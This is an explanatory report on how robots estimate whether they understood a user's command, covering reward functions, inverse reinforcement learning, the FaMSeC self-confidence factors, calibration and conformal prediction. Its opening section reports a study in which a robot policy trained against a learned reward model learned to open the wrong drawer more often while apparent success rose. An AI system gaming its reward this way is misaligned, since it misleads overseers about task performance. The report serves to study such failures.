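# How a robot can estimate whether it has understood what its user wants

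## Commands, reward functions and confidence

Intent confidence is the probability that a robot assigns to having understood a command as its user meant it. The robot needs this estimate because its software must first translate the command into a goal that a planner can use, and the translation can be wrong. The goal is often a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each state or action so that higher totals mean better performance. If the rule is wrong, the robot can plan and move well but still do the wrong thing. For example, if the user asks for the middle drawer, the robot may smoothly open the upper one and record no error.

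*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how a faulty reward function can produce this outcome. The researchers used Robometer, a learned model that scores camera images of a robot against a written instruction. Robometer scored a run that opened the upper drawer as highly as one that correctly opened the middle drawer. The researchers trained a robot's control program in simulation to earn high Robometer scores, then ran it on a real arm. The arm opened the wrong drawer and failed the task in 8.3% of 120 trials before the training and in 24.2% afterwards. Success also rose, from 10.8% to 17.5%, so the training would have looked like an improvement to anyone who checked only the success rate. When the researchers repeated the training with only the reward changed, using the simulator's own record of whether the middle drawer had opened, success reached 20.0% and the wrong-drawer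 rate was 10.0%.

Ordinary commands leave room for such errors. *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) lists "Clean this table" as vague, because it doesn't specify where the task ends, and "Bring me the small box" as ambiguous. "Stay away", an example from *Masked IRL* (2025), omits what the robot should stay away from. Even a fairly explicit request can lose information when it is turned into a goal for the robot. If a user wants a red book brought to the sofa and wants the robot to keep out of part of the room while fetching it, a goal that records only the book's final position omits the restriction on the robot's path. As Quartey (2026) notes in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, checking a plan against its task specification can miss such errors, because a plan can satisfy a specification that misrepresents the instruction.

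*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps that connect a user's intentions to a robot's behavior. The robot parses the intentions into an objective, such as a reward function. A solver combines the objective with a model of the world to produce a plan. The robot acts on the plan, and the user may give feedback on the outcomes. If the robot misinterprets the user's intentions in the first step, planning and acting don't reveal the error, because the solver and the motors work from the reward function they receive. The user's feedback is the first step that uses the intended performance measure, which is the standard by which the user would judge the robot's behavior, whether or not the user can write it down.

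### Markov decision processes

To define exactly how a reward function affects a robot's behavior, most of this literature uses the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of repeated choice in which chance affects what happens next. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition model that gives the probability of each next state after each action, a reward for each state and action, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the future depends only on the present state and action (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026). The state therefore has to include everything about the past that still matters.

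Israelsen and colleagues illustrate the model with a self-driving doughnut truck that must cross a road network while a motorcycle gang tries to intercept it. The state is the positions of the truck and the gang. The actions are to go straight, turn left, turn right, go back or stay. Their sample reward function gives −100 for each time step on the road, −1000 if the gang catches the truck and +1000 on arrival.

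A policy, written π, is a rule that picks an action in every state. Its value in a state s is the total reward that the robot can expect if it starts there and follows the policy:

V(s) = E[ r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + γ³·r₃ + … ]

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ is the reward at the next, and E is the average over all random outcomes. Solving the MDP means finding a policy with the highest value. Gammelli and colleagues write the same problem with costs to minimize, which mainly changes the sign. They call the criterion risk-neutral because it depends only on the average.

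The reward numbers determine how much risk of capture the truck should accept. This example uses the truck's rewards with γ = 0.9 and assumes that each trip ends at arrival or capture. A safe road takes three steps and then arrives, for a total of −100 − 90 − 81 + 729 = 458. A short road takes two steps and then arrives, for −100 − 90 + 810 = 620, but the gang may be waiting at the second step, which would make the total −100 − 900 = −1000. If the probability of capture is p, the short road's average total is 620 − 1620p, which is higher than the safe road's total when p is below 10%.

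Suppose the owner actually regards a capture as twice as bad, −2000 instead of −1000. The break-even risk falls to about 6.4%. At a risk of 8%, a truck using the original numbers takes the short road, which is worth 490 by those numbers, compared with 458 for the other road. By the owner's numbers, the short road is worth only 418. The solver has made no error and better driving would not help, because the fault is a wrong entry in the reward function.

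### Inferring a reward function from what people do

People rarely state such numbers, but they act on something like them. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behavior, assuming that the behavior roughly maximizes it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) illustrates the appeal with driving. Instead of deciding by hand how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign, an engineer collects recordings of human drivers and looks for the weights that would make their driving sensible. However, many reward functions fit the same behavior. A function that gives zero everywhere fits all behavior, because it makes every action equally good. Ng and Russell dealt with this by preferring reward functions that made the observed behavior clearly better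 than the alternatives and that rewarded only a few states. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the problem as ill-posed. Bayesian IRL, a later variant, keeps several candidate functions and assigns each a probability, which is closer to what a robot needs to report how sure it is.

Ng and Russell took the observed behavior to be optimal. Real users take the wrong turn, or pick the second-best option because they were not paying attention. The usual remedy is a noisy-choice model, which the field calls Boltzmann rationality:

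P(choice) = exp(β × reward of the choice) / sum of exp(β × reward) over all the options

The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person is assumed to choose what the reward function rates highest. At β = 0 all options are equally likely, and as β grows the probability of the best option approaches 1. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that one formula of this kind covers many sorts of evidence about what a person wants. A demonstration is a choice among all the motions the person could have shown, and pressing the off switch is a choice between stopping the robot and letting it carry on. They also justified the exponential form as the one that requires the weakest assumptions (in the technical sense of maximum entropy) about a person whose choices come, on average, within some fixed distance of the best.

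Researchers disagree about whether noise describes human error well. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that it cannot account for all the ways in which people fall short of optimal choice. But *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that a noisy-choice model with a fitted β approximates many systematic biases well enough to improve the inferred reward, and that setting β too high is especially harmful. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which studies learning from people's comparisons of AI outputs, still calls the noisy-choice model standard, but proposes varying β with the expected reliability of each answer instead of fixing a single value, as is common.

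### The delivery robot

From here on, this report uses a much smaller example than the doughnut truck. A delivery robot can take route A, B or C, and its user has said something like "take the good route". The robot picks its interpretation from an intent list, which is a predefined set of reward functions, in this case two.

| Intent | Route A | Route B | Route C |
|---|---|---|---|
| "fast" | 2 | 1 | 0 |
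| "low traffic" | 0 | 1 | 2 |

This MDP has one decision and no later steps to discount, so the value of a route is just its reward. If the robot decides that the user meant "fast", it takes A. If the user actually meant "low traffic", the robot gets a reward of 0 by the user's measure when it could have got 2, however well it drives.

The robot also needs a model of the user, who sometimes picks a route personally and so reveals something about the intent. Let the probability of each pick be proportional to exp(β × reward), with β = 1. For a user whose intent is "fast", the three weights are

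- A: exp(2) = 7.389
- B: exp(1) = 2.718
- C: exp(0) = 1.000

and they add up to 11.107. Dividing each weight by that sum gives 7.389 / 11.107 = 66.5% for A, 2.718 / 11.107 = 24.5% for B and 1.000 / 11.107 = 9.0% for C. For a user who wants "low traffic" the figures for A and C change places and B stays at 24.5%.

So the model expects even a user in a hurry to pick something other than the fastest route about one time in three. A different β changes that a good deal:

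| β, with intent "fast" | Route A | Route B | Route C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |

Setting β to 1 is a convention. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the common form of the model, which leaves β out, amounts to assuming this value. The value means little apart from the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward in the intent list has the same effect as doubling β. This is why, as the survey also notes, nobody can estimate β from choices without already having a reward function. Adding the same number to the rewards of all three routes has no effect.

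### Confidence about intent, confidence of success, and trust

"Confidence" can mean three different quantities in this area, and any one can be high while the others are low. Intent confidence is the probability the robot gives to its interpretation matching the user's intended performance measure. For the delivery robot, it is the probability that the user meant "fast". Confidence of completing the task is a forecast of whether the robot will carry it out, for example by reaching the end of route A. Trust is the user's confidence in the robot.

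If a robot's chance of having understood the user is independent of its chance of completing the task, the chance that it does both is the product of the two. Suppose the robot is 60% confident that the user wants "fast", which would make route A the right choice, and knows route A well enough to expect to complete it 99 times in 100. The chance that it completes a delivery along the route the user wanted is then 0.60 × 0.99, or about 59%. A display that reads "99%" would be accurate about the driving but would badly mislead the user about the delivery. For this reason, Israelsen and colleagues list "alignment with user intent" and "expected outcome assessment" separately among the five components of machine self-confidence, which is a robot's own estimate of its ability to carry out a task as required.

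The remedies differ too. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) describes a robot system that generates several candidate motions and predicts how each would turn out. A vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, then compares the predictions with the instruction. If several outcomes plausibly fit, the robot asks the user a question, which takes a few seconds. If none fits, it asks a person to step in and correct its movements, and learns from the correction. A single low score would not distinguish between these two cases. The model's scores also had to be adjusted before they were useful, because such models are often overconfident when the instruction is ambiguous. With adjusted scores, the system did 30% better in ambiguous scenarios than earlier methods that used unadjusted ones.

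*Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2018) defines trust as a psychological state in which someone willingly depends on another party, having considered that party's characteristics. The robot's reports can raise or lower a user's trust, but its internal calculations don't determine it. Too much trust leads to misuse, where the user relies on the robot for more than it can do, and too little leads to disuse, where the user switches it off too early. The trust people report doesn't determine how they will act either. The paper cites an experiment in which feedback on a system's performance raised users' reported trust without a corresponding change in their behavior. A user may trust the delivery robot completely after fifty good trips, all on days when speed was what mattered, and have no reason to notice that its interpretation of today's command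 is close to a coin toss.

### Calibration

A probability is worth reporting only if it bears some relation to how often the robot is right. Confidence is calibrated when it matches frequency, so that interpretations held at 90% are right about 90% of the time. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, state the condition for a robot's confidence C that it will complete its task, with Y = 1 for success and Y = 0 for failure:

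P(Y = 1 | C = c) = c, for every c between 0 and 1

The same definition applies to intent if Y = 1 means that the interpretation matched what the user wanted. If the delivery robot is 90% confident in its interpretation on 100 occasions and is right on 90 of them, it is calibrated at that level. If it is right on 70, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

The definition says "for every c" because errors at different confidence levels can cancel out in the average. Suppose a robot is 90% confident in its interpretation of 100 commands and 60% confident in its interpretation of another 100, and it is right on 75 in each group. Its average confidence and its accuracy are both 75%, even though it is overconfident by 15 points in the first group and underconfident by 15 points in the second. Expected calibration error, the usual summary measure, detects this because it averages the size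 of the gap in each group, which gives 15 points here.

Calibration alone is also not enough. If half of all users want "fast" and half want "low traffic", a robot that ignores the command and always reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated but useless. The Brier score, which Zollo and Zemel also use, penalizes this. It is the average squared difference between the robot's confidence and the result, which is 1 if the robot was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. The robot that always reports 50% scores 0.25, while one that reports 90% and is right nine times in ten scores 0.09.

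An engineer can often score task completion automatically, since a simulator can detect whether a drawer opened. Intent is harder to score because someone has to know what the user meant each time, and usually only the user does.

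## Intent as one part of a robot's self-assessment

Scoring a robot's understanding of commands grew out of the broader idea that a machine should rate its own fitness for a task. According to Israelsen and colleagues, Hutchins and three co-authors coined the term "machine self-confidence" in 2015 for a display that warned users about gaps in a system's perception and decision-making while it worked. Experts judged how reliable the system would be in different conditions and entered the display's values by hand. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) mention two parts of this work: a model of how the system senses, plans and acts, and a "Trust Annunciator Panel" that showed the operator the system's confidence.

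*A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2022) points out that experts who assign values by hand must supply one in advance for every scenario the system could meet. Ten kinds of road, ten of weather and ten of command already make a thousand combinations, and a robot that receives an eleventh kind of command has no value to report.

Researchers soon looked for ways for the machine to calculate the values itself. In 2016 Sweet and three co-authors described planning software that estimates its probability of success and how strongly that estimate depends on uncertain data. Their method had no separate score for intent, so a low value could come from a difficult road or a misunderstood command. That same year Matthew Aitken divided self-confidence into five factors, including interpretation of the user's commands, in a master's thesis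 at the University of Colorado Boulder and a workshop paper with four co-authors. His colleagues at Boulder built this into a framework called Factorized Machine Self-Confidence (FaMSeC). *Toward Transparent Communication of Machine Self-Confidence for Uncertain Decision-Making* (McGinley and Ahmed, 2020) calls the intent factor "command interpretation", and by 2025 its name had become "alignment with user intent".

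### The five factors

Each FaMSeC factor covers one stage in getting from a command to a result. For each factor, the robot compares something it can calculate with a standard that a person has set.

| Factor | What it measures | What feeds it |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Whether the robot turned the user's wishes into the right task | The command and the reward function derived from it |
| Model validity | Whether the robot's model of the world predicts what it then observes | Logs of states and actions from earlier runs |
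| Solver quality | How the robot's planner compares with a trusted, usually slower one | Simulated rewards from the robot's planner and predicted rewards for the trusted one |
| Outcome assessment | How far the likely results exceed or fall short of what the user will accept | Simulated results of the chosen plan |
| Past experience | How this robot and similar ones have fared on related tasks | Records of earlier tasks |

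*Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2018) describes the scores on a scale from −1 to +1. A score of −1 means that some aspect of the task is completely beyond what the system can handle, and +1 means that every aspect is well within it. The scale is a convention, and not all factors use it. Solver quality runs from 0 to 2, where 1 means that the robot's planner does as well as the trusted planner.

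Outcome assessment shows how such a score works in practice. The robot simulates its plan many times and records the total reward of each run. The user sets a minimum acceptable total. Let U be the average amount by which runs exceed the minimum, counting runs below it as zero, and let L be the average amount by which runs fall short, counting runs above it as zero. In its simplest form, the score that Israelsen and colleagues use in 2025 is

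score = (U − L) / (U + L)

On the doughnut truck's short road, safe arrival was worth 620 and capture −1000. With an 8% risk of capture and a minimum of 0, U is 0.92 × 620 = 570.4 and L is 0.08 × 1000 = 80, so the score is 490.4 / 650.4, or about 0.75. The safe road has a lower average reward but scores +1, because its reward never falls below the minimum. The main reason for calculating the score separately is that it contains information the average leaves out.

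These numbers come from the truck's own reward function. If the owner considers capture twice as bad as the function's penalty implies, the total for a captured truck becomes −1900, L rises to 152 and the score falls to about 0.58. The truck would still report 0.75, because its simulations use the penalty it was given.

### Why a high score cannot make up for a low one

The delivery robot gives a more extreme case. Suppose its user will accept any route worth at least 1. The robot decides the user meant "fast" and takes route A, which is worth 2 by that reward function, so its outcome score is +1. Its planner has found the best route, so solver quality is also at its maximum. Both scores are correct for the "fast" task, but if the user meant "low traffic", route A is worth 0 and the outcome score by the user's measure is −1.

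For this reason, averaging the factors makes little sense. If intent scores −0.5 and the other four score +0.9, the average is a reassuring +0.62. Israelsen and colleagues argue that a low score on one factor can dominate the whole assessment, and suggest reporting either all five values or the worst one. Reporting the worst requires putting the factors on a common scale, because a 1 for solver quality means parity with another planner, while a 1 for outcome assessment means complete confidence.

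Some factors also have to be assessed before others can be interpreted. An outcome score is informative about the task only if solver quality is high, but the solver score can be trusted whatever the outcome score is. In a simulation with the doughnut truck, Israelsen and colleagues stopped the planner before it had settled on a good plan. Every simulated run then ended with a negative reward, and the outcome score was −1. That score was right for that plan, but someone who saw it alone could have blamed the road network instead of the planner. Intent comes before both solver quality and outcome, because the reward function determines which plans and outcomes count as good.

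### The intent factor in 2018

In the 2018 paper, Israelsen and colleagues define the intent factor as how well the system has understood the user's intentions and translated them into a task that suits the situation. Their example is a natural-language interface that maps what the user says to reward functions, using a fixed vocabulary for each type of mission. The factor would score how well that mapping worked.

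In the framework's example, an unmanned vehicle leads a convoy through a road network while a pursuer tries to catch it. A supervisor can tell the vehicle to head aggressively for the exit or to proceed very cautiously. A fixed vocabulary could link each instruction to its own reward function, with a larger penalty for capture when the instruction is to be cautious.

The paper also specifies that the intent score should be +1 if the reward function perfectly encodes the supervisor's preferences, even on the vehicle's first attempt at the task, when its past-experience score is 0. The intent score should be 0 if the supervisor's input leaves the reward function uncertain. These requirements fix only two points on the scale, and nobody had yet written a formula for the score.

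A fixed vocabulary also makes it hard for a robot to notice that it has missed part of a command. Suppose the delivery robot's user says "take the fast route, but not past the school". The word "fast" selects a reward function, but if the vocabulary has no entry for schools, the rest of the command has no effect. A score based only on the recognized words would be high even though the robot missed half of the request.

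### Correctness and coverage

By 2025, Israelsen and colleagues had widened the intent factor from the reward function to the whole Markov decision process, including its states, actions and transition model. They divide the factor into two parts:

- **Correctness** is the extent to which the preferences encoded in the model match the user's preferences.
- **Coverage** is the extent to which the parts of the model are necessary and sufficient to describe everything relevant about the task.

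The doughnut truck can fail in either way. If the owner considers capture twice as bad as the reward function's penalty implies, the model has a correctness fault, because it represents captures but gives them the wrong value. If the owner also wants the truck to be courteous to other drivers, the model has a coverage fault. The truck's state contains only its own position and the gang's, so no choice of reward values can penalize cutting in front of another car.

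When the states, actions and transition model already describe the task completely, the robot only has to assess correctness. Israelsen and colleagues think existing methods, including inverse reinforcement learning, could readily be adapted to assess it against the user's true preferences.

An intent list complicates the division, because a robot's model can have full coverage even when none of the listed intents is correct. Suppose the delivery robot's user wants a compromise between speed and traffic, and would give route B a 1 and the other routes a 0. The robot's model can express this preference because it distinguishes the three routes. But the listed intents are "fast", which ranks A first, and "low traffic", which ranks C first, so neither is right.

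Coverage is the harder part to score. Israelsen and colleagues knew of no technique for it, but they described some properties that a measure should have. Adding a relevant variable to the state, such as the positions of other cars, should raise the score, and removing one should lower it. Two models that describe the task equally well should get the same score even if they look different, such as when one stores distances in meters and the other in feet. The second requirement is hard to meet because any task has infinitely many equivalent descriptions.

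Their ideas for meeting these requirements are openly speculative. One is to use language models to draw out a user's goals and check them. Another is to train a neural network to measure how far a candidate model is from one that describes the task acceptably. The second idea assumes that someone already has an acceptable model, which a robot with a coverage problem lacks. Statistical tests can check whether any listed intent fits what the user does, but if none fits, they don't identify the missing one.

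### Which factors researchers had computed by 2025

Aitken's 2016 method calculated only outcome assessment. It set the other four factors to +1, so it assumed that the robot had interpreted the command perfectly. Israelsen, Ahmed and their co-authors then developed the method for solver quality. Israelsen and Ahmed report that, as of 2022, researchers studying these two factors had assumed that the robot understood the user's intent perfectly and had perfect models.

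Little had changed by 2025. Israelsen and colleagues give detailed calculations only for outcome assessment and solver quality. They also cite 2024 work by Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir that used a version of model validity based on a "surprise index", which indicates when a robot's observations are unlikely under its model. None of this work calculated an intent score.

Later implementations extended the framework in other directions. *Competency Self-Assessments for a Learning-based Autonomous Aircraft System* (Conlon, Acharya and colleagues, 2025) applied it to an aircraft that learns its model of the world, but the factor it defined was a generalized form of outcome assessment. Outside FaMSeC, *Improving Robot Proficiency Self Assessment via Meta Assessment* (Cao, Crandall and Goodrich) trained one model to correct another model's self-assessments and measured the result with expected calibration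 error. The tests covered simulated navigation and a robot-arm task, and concerned the robot's ability to do a task. *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams* places the perception of human intentions in a separate stage, after the robot has assessed itself and told the human the result.

The intent factor lagged behind because it comes early in the process. A robot can calculate outcome assessment and solver quality by running simulations, which produce as many rewards as it needs. More simulations don't help it assess intent, because the simulator doesn't contain the user's preferences. Israelsen and colleagues observe more generally that the earlier a stage comes, the more it depends on human judgment and the harder it is to find quantities to compare.

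The form of the score is not the obstacle. Their outcome formula has a simpler version that uses only the probabilities of a favorable and an unfavorable result. If understanding the user counts as the favorable result and the robot's intent confidence is c, that version gives

score = c − (1 − c) = 2c − 1

A robot that is 60% confident in its interpretation would have an intent score of +0.2. A score of 0 would mean 50% confidence, which is no better than chance for the delivery robot's two equally likely intents. FaMSeC doesn't prescribe this conversion for intent, and using it would still require a justified value of c.

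Israelsen and colleagues describe tests that use the Brier score to compare a robot's outcome forecasts with actual or simulated results. They warn that a robot's self-assessments rest largely on its own version of the task, which may be wrong from the start, and that an external standard only partly protects against this error.

### What people do with reported confidence

A confidence score is useful only if people make better decisions when they see it. Brett Israelsen tested this in a 2019 doctoral thesis with 255 paid online participants, who supervised a simulated delivery truck. For each of 40 delivery problems, participants decided whether to dispatch the truck or cancel. Some saw outcome assessment, solver quality or both, and a control group saw neither. The penalty was heavy for dispatching a truck that was then captured and light for canceling. According to Israelsen and Ahmed,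 the reports strongly improved participants' total scores, raised their stated trust more weakly and hardly changed how long they took to decide.

Conlon and colleagues gave people more control over the robot. Their 155 online participants guided a simulated robot through a grid to a marked goal, and could switch at any time between driving it themselves and letting it drive. Craters ended the task in failure, and debris could push the robot off course when it drove itself. Participants began each task with five bonus points. They lost all five for a failure, three for giving up and a tenth of a point for each move they made by hand, so they had a reason to let the robot drive when that was safe.

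In half of the experiment's conditions, the robots followed a good plan, and in the rest they chose about half of their actions from the plan and the others at random. Some participants saw informed reports and others saw reports picked at random. Every participant also did a set of tasks with no report. To produce an informed report, the robot simulated its plan 100 times, calculated an outcome score with a minimum acceptable reward of 0 and converted the score into one of five labels, from "very bad" to "very good" confidence in reaching the goal. Because the simulations followed the plan, even the informed reports apparently described better driving than participants would see from robots that drove partly at random.

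| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Good driving or partly random driving | Fewer failures with good driving (Cramér's V = 0.35) |
| Informed report or no report | Fewer failures with the report (V = 0.22) |
| Trust in the robot's capability, informed report or none | Slightly higher, not significant (p = 0.06) |
| Trust in the robot's reliability, informed report or none | Slightly higher, not significant (p = 0.25) |

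On Cramér's V, which measures the strength of an association from 0 to 1, the reports had a moderate effect on results, smaller than that of good driving. Participants also gave up more often when they saw a report, so some of the avoided failures may be abandoned tasks rather than successes. The test comparing reports treated its 904 tasks as independent although each person did several, which makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is. A second paper, *‘I’m Confident This Will End Poorly’* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), reports better performance, better-informed choices about when to use the robot's automatic mode, and increased trust.

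The clearest change was in how much participants drove the robot themselves. They took over more when it reported low confidence and left more to it when it reported high confidence. They tended to do this whether or not the report was accurate, so a random confidence label could also change their behavior.

Both user studies tested outcome confidence, not intent confidence. In the navigation study, the goal was marked on the map, the researchers had fixed the minimum acceptable reward, and the robot had no command to interpret. People might treat an intent score differently, because they know what they meant and can rephrase a command instead of taking the controls. But they can use that knowledge only if the robot shows its interpretation. For example, a user who sees "fast route, 60%" can correct the robot before it leaves, whereas "very good confidence" gives them little reason to check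 the route.

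## Turning a command into calibrated probabilities over listed intents

Before a robot can display "fast route, 60%", its software must give every listed intent a number. Engineers have obtained these numbers from translation programs, joystick movements and large language models. The raw numbers rank the intents but may not be calibrated, and checking their calibration requires commands whose meaning is known.

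### From an English sentence to a reward function

Earlier systems often turned a command directly into a sequence of actions, which could fail once someone moved the furniture. In *Grounding English Commands to Reward Functions*, MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues (2015) turned the command into a reward function and had a planner choose the actions. What their system learned carried over to new environments and to a second robot with different actions from the training robot.

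MacGlashan, Littman and colleagues, in *Training an Agent to Ground Commands with Reward and Punishment*, a related paper from 2014, describe the underlying model in detail. Their example is a house with a red, a green and a blue room, a yellow chair and a blue chair. The program scores a command in five steps:

1. A designer supplies task templates. One gives a reward of 1 when a certain object is in a certain room and 0 otherwise. Another does the same for the robot's own position. Neither specifies which object or room.
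2. The program fills the blanks with whatever is in the house. Two chairs and three rooms make six carrying tasks, and the robot can also go to any of three rooms, so the intent list has nine entries.
3. For each task, the program collects descriptions that are true of the objects involved, such as "the chair is yellow" and "the room is red".
4. It writes the template and descriptions as a string of code words, such as "blockInRoom block room isYellow block isRed room", where "block" means any movable object. A statistical translation model called IBM Model 2 treats the string as a foreign sentence and calculates how likely the user's English words are as its translation.
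5. Bayes' rule combines that likelihood with each task's starting probability.

In symbols, with t for the task, e for the English command, s for the state of the house, l for a template and c for a set of descriptions:

P(t | e, s) ∝ Σₗ P(l | s) · P(t | s, l) · Σ꜀ P(c | s, l, t) · P(e | l, c)

The sign ∝ means that the program divides the nine results by their total, so that they add up to 1.

The starting probabilities matter when a command is short. Suppose someone says only "red room, please", and the translation model gives those words the same probability whether the task is going to the red room, taking the yellow chair there or taking the blue chair there. The program splits the starting probability equally between the two templates, then among each template's tasks. Going to the red room starts at 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, and each chair task at 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/12. If the words rule out everything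 else, the result is 50% for going and 25% for each chair. Adding a third chair would leave the 50% unchanged and cut each chair task to about 17%. The 50% comes from the designer's decision to write two templates, and nobody has checked how often people who say "red room, please" want the robot to come without a chair.

The translation model learns word meanings from examples, which in the 2015 work were commands paired with demonstrations, without task labels. The project's code, *commandsToTasks* by jmacglashan, uses inverse reinforcement learning to estimate how likely each listed task is for each demonstration, and weights the training examples accordingly. The accuracy given in its instructions, about 85%, was measured on the same commands the model had learned from. An earlier technical report, *Translating English to Reward Functions* (MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues, 2014),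 paired the task model with two language models.

Neural networks soon did better at the translation step. *Accurately and Efficiently Interpreting Human-Robot Instructions of Varying Granularities* (Arumugam, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2017) used 3,047 commands collected from online workers who had watched videos of a simulated robot. IBM Model 2 picked the right reward function for 27% of the commands, and a recurrent neural network did so for 80%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the 2015 system, because IBM Model 2 was tested without that system's models of tasks and behavior, which would have ruled out many improbable answers.

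Some of the network's errors came from ambiguity in the commands. It interpreted 31% of commands to go north as commands to go south. The robot in the videos faced south, and some workers called that direction "north" because it was straight ahead from the robot's point of view. If a robot reported 55% for north and 45% for south instead of only its top answer, the user could see the conflict and would have a reason to intervene. The study measured how often the top answer was right, so it doesn't show whether answers reported at 55% would have been right about 55% of the time.

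### Inferring a goal from a joystick

A command need not be a sentence. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, built a system for people who steer a robot arm with a joystick, which is tiring because the arm can move in many ways and the stick in few. A camera on the arm's wrist finds the objects on the table, and their positions become the intent list. The robot then scores each object g at every moment t:

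c(t, g) = 0.3 × (u_h · u_g) + 0.7 × exp(−d)

Here u_h is the direction the user pushes the stick, u_g is the direction from the gripper to the object, and d is the distance between them. For a full push, the product u_h · u_g is 1 if the user steers straight at the object, 0 at a right angle to it and −1 directly away from it. The arm's movement blends the user's command with the robot's own move toward the highest-scoring object. The robot's share rises with that object's score, up to 80%.

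Suppose a cup stands 0.1 meters from the gripper and a bottle 0.5 meters away. The user pushes straight toward the bottle, at a right angle to the direction of the cup. The cup scores 0.7 × exp(−0.1) = 0.63 and the bottle 0.3 + 0.7 × exp(−0.5) = 0.72. If the user lets go of the stick, the bottle's score falls to 0.42 and the robot heads for the cup.

These scores add up to 1.36, so they can't be probabilities. If a second bottle stood right beside the first, both would score about 0.72, even though the robot couldn't tell which one the user wanted. Measuring distance in centimeters would almost eliminate the second term.

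This hardly matters for steering, because the user can feel the arm drift and correct it. The researchers tuned the two weights in a small pilot study, partly to make these corrections easy. In a study with 18 users, the system performed as well as one that knew the possible goals in advance, and it required much less effort than steering without assistance.

Reporting a confidence to the user is harder. Dividing the bottle's score by the total gives 53%. Putting the scores into the noisy-choice formula gives 52% with β = 1 and 71% with β = 10. All three calculations rank the bottle first. Choosing among them requires a record of what people went on to pick up, because the formula gives no reason to prefer any of them.

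### Multiple choice for language models

A language model can write the candidate interpretations itself, so it doesn't need a designer's templates. Scoring each candidate by the probability the model assigns to that sentence tends to penalize longer ones, because a sentence's probability is the product of the probabilities of its parts. "Take the route with the least traffic" could lose to "take the fast route" partly because it is longer.

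*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) avoids this with a method called KnowNo. The language model first writes four possible next steps for the robot. The software labels them A to D, adds option E, "an option not listed here", and asks the model which is correct. The model then has to predict only one letter, and the probability it gives each letter becomes that option's score. For the delivery robot, "fast" might get 60% and "low traffic" 40%.

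Adding up to 1 doesn't make these numbers calibrated. A language model learns to predict text, and its training text contains no record of what this user means by "the good route". The format can also distort the scores. When KnowNo was run with GPT-3.5, the model favored options D and E over A and B, so an interpretation could gain or lose probability just from its place in the list.

### Measuring and correcting the error

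For N labeled commands, grouped by the robot's confidence, the formula for expected calibration error (ECE) is

ECE = Σ (commands in the group / N) × |accuracy in the group − average confidence in the group|

For the Brier score, with confidence c and result y (1 or 0), it is

Brier score = average of (c − y)²

Suppose the delivery robot has interpreted 20 labeled commands. It was 90% confident in ten of its interpretations, of which seven were right, and 60% confident in the other ten, of which six were right. Its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 20 points in the first group and matches it in the second, so the ECE is 10 points. In the first group, the squared error is 0.01 for each right answer and 0.81 for each wrong one, for a total of 2.50. The second group adds 2.40, so the Brier score is 4.90 / 20 = 0.245.

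A simple correction is Platt scaling, which replaces each confidence c with

1 / (1 + exp(−(a·c + b)))

and chooses a and b to fit the labeled results. With a = 1.47 and b = −0.48, a confidence of 90% becomes 70% and 60% stays at 60%. The ECE falls to about zero but the Brier score only to 0.225, because the robot is still wrong about seven commands in 20 and can't tell which ones. On the −1 to +1 scale, where the intent score is 2c − 1, the robot's score for its most confident interpretations drops from +0.8 to +0.4.

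The robot still chooses the same interpretations, and only the probabilities it reports for them change. Twenty commands are far too few in practice, because a robot that is right 50% or 90% of the time could easily get seven out of ten right. An engineer needs many more commands to fit the constants, and a separate set to test them.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction leaves the individual probabilities as they are. It uses labeled commands to find a cutoff, such that the intents above the cutoff include the right one at a rate the engineer has chosen in advance. The recipe has five steps:

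1. Collect N commands and record what each user meant. Here N is 99.
2. For each command, calculate a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right intent. If the right intent got 80%, the score is 0.20.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate ε, here 10%. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up. This is the 90th smallest. Call it q.
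4. For a new command, keep every intent with a probability of at least 1 − q.
5. If exactly one intent remains, act on it. Otherwise, ask the user.

If q is 0.75, the robot keeps every intent with a probability of at least 0.25. When the model assigns 0.6 to "fast" and 0.4 to "low traffic", both stay on the list, so the robot asks which one the user meant. If the split is 0.85 to 0.15, only the more probable intent stays, and the robot sets off.

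Ren and colleagues state the guarantee as

P(the right intent is among those kept) ≥ 1 − ε

It follows from an argument about ranks. If the new command and the 99 old ones all come independently from the same source, the new command's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 100th. In 90 cases out of 100, it is among the 90 lowest and so no higher than q. The right intent then has a probability of at least 1 − q, so it stays on the list.

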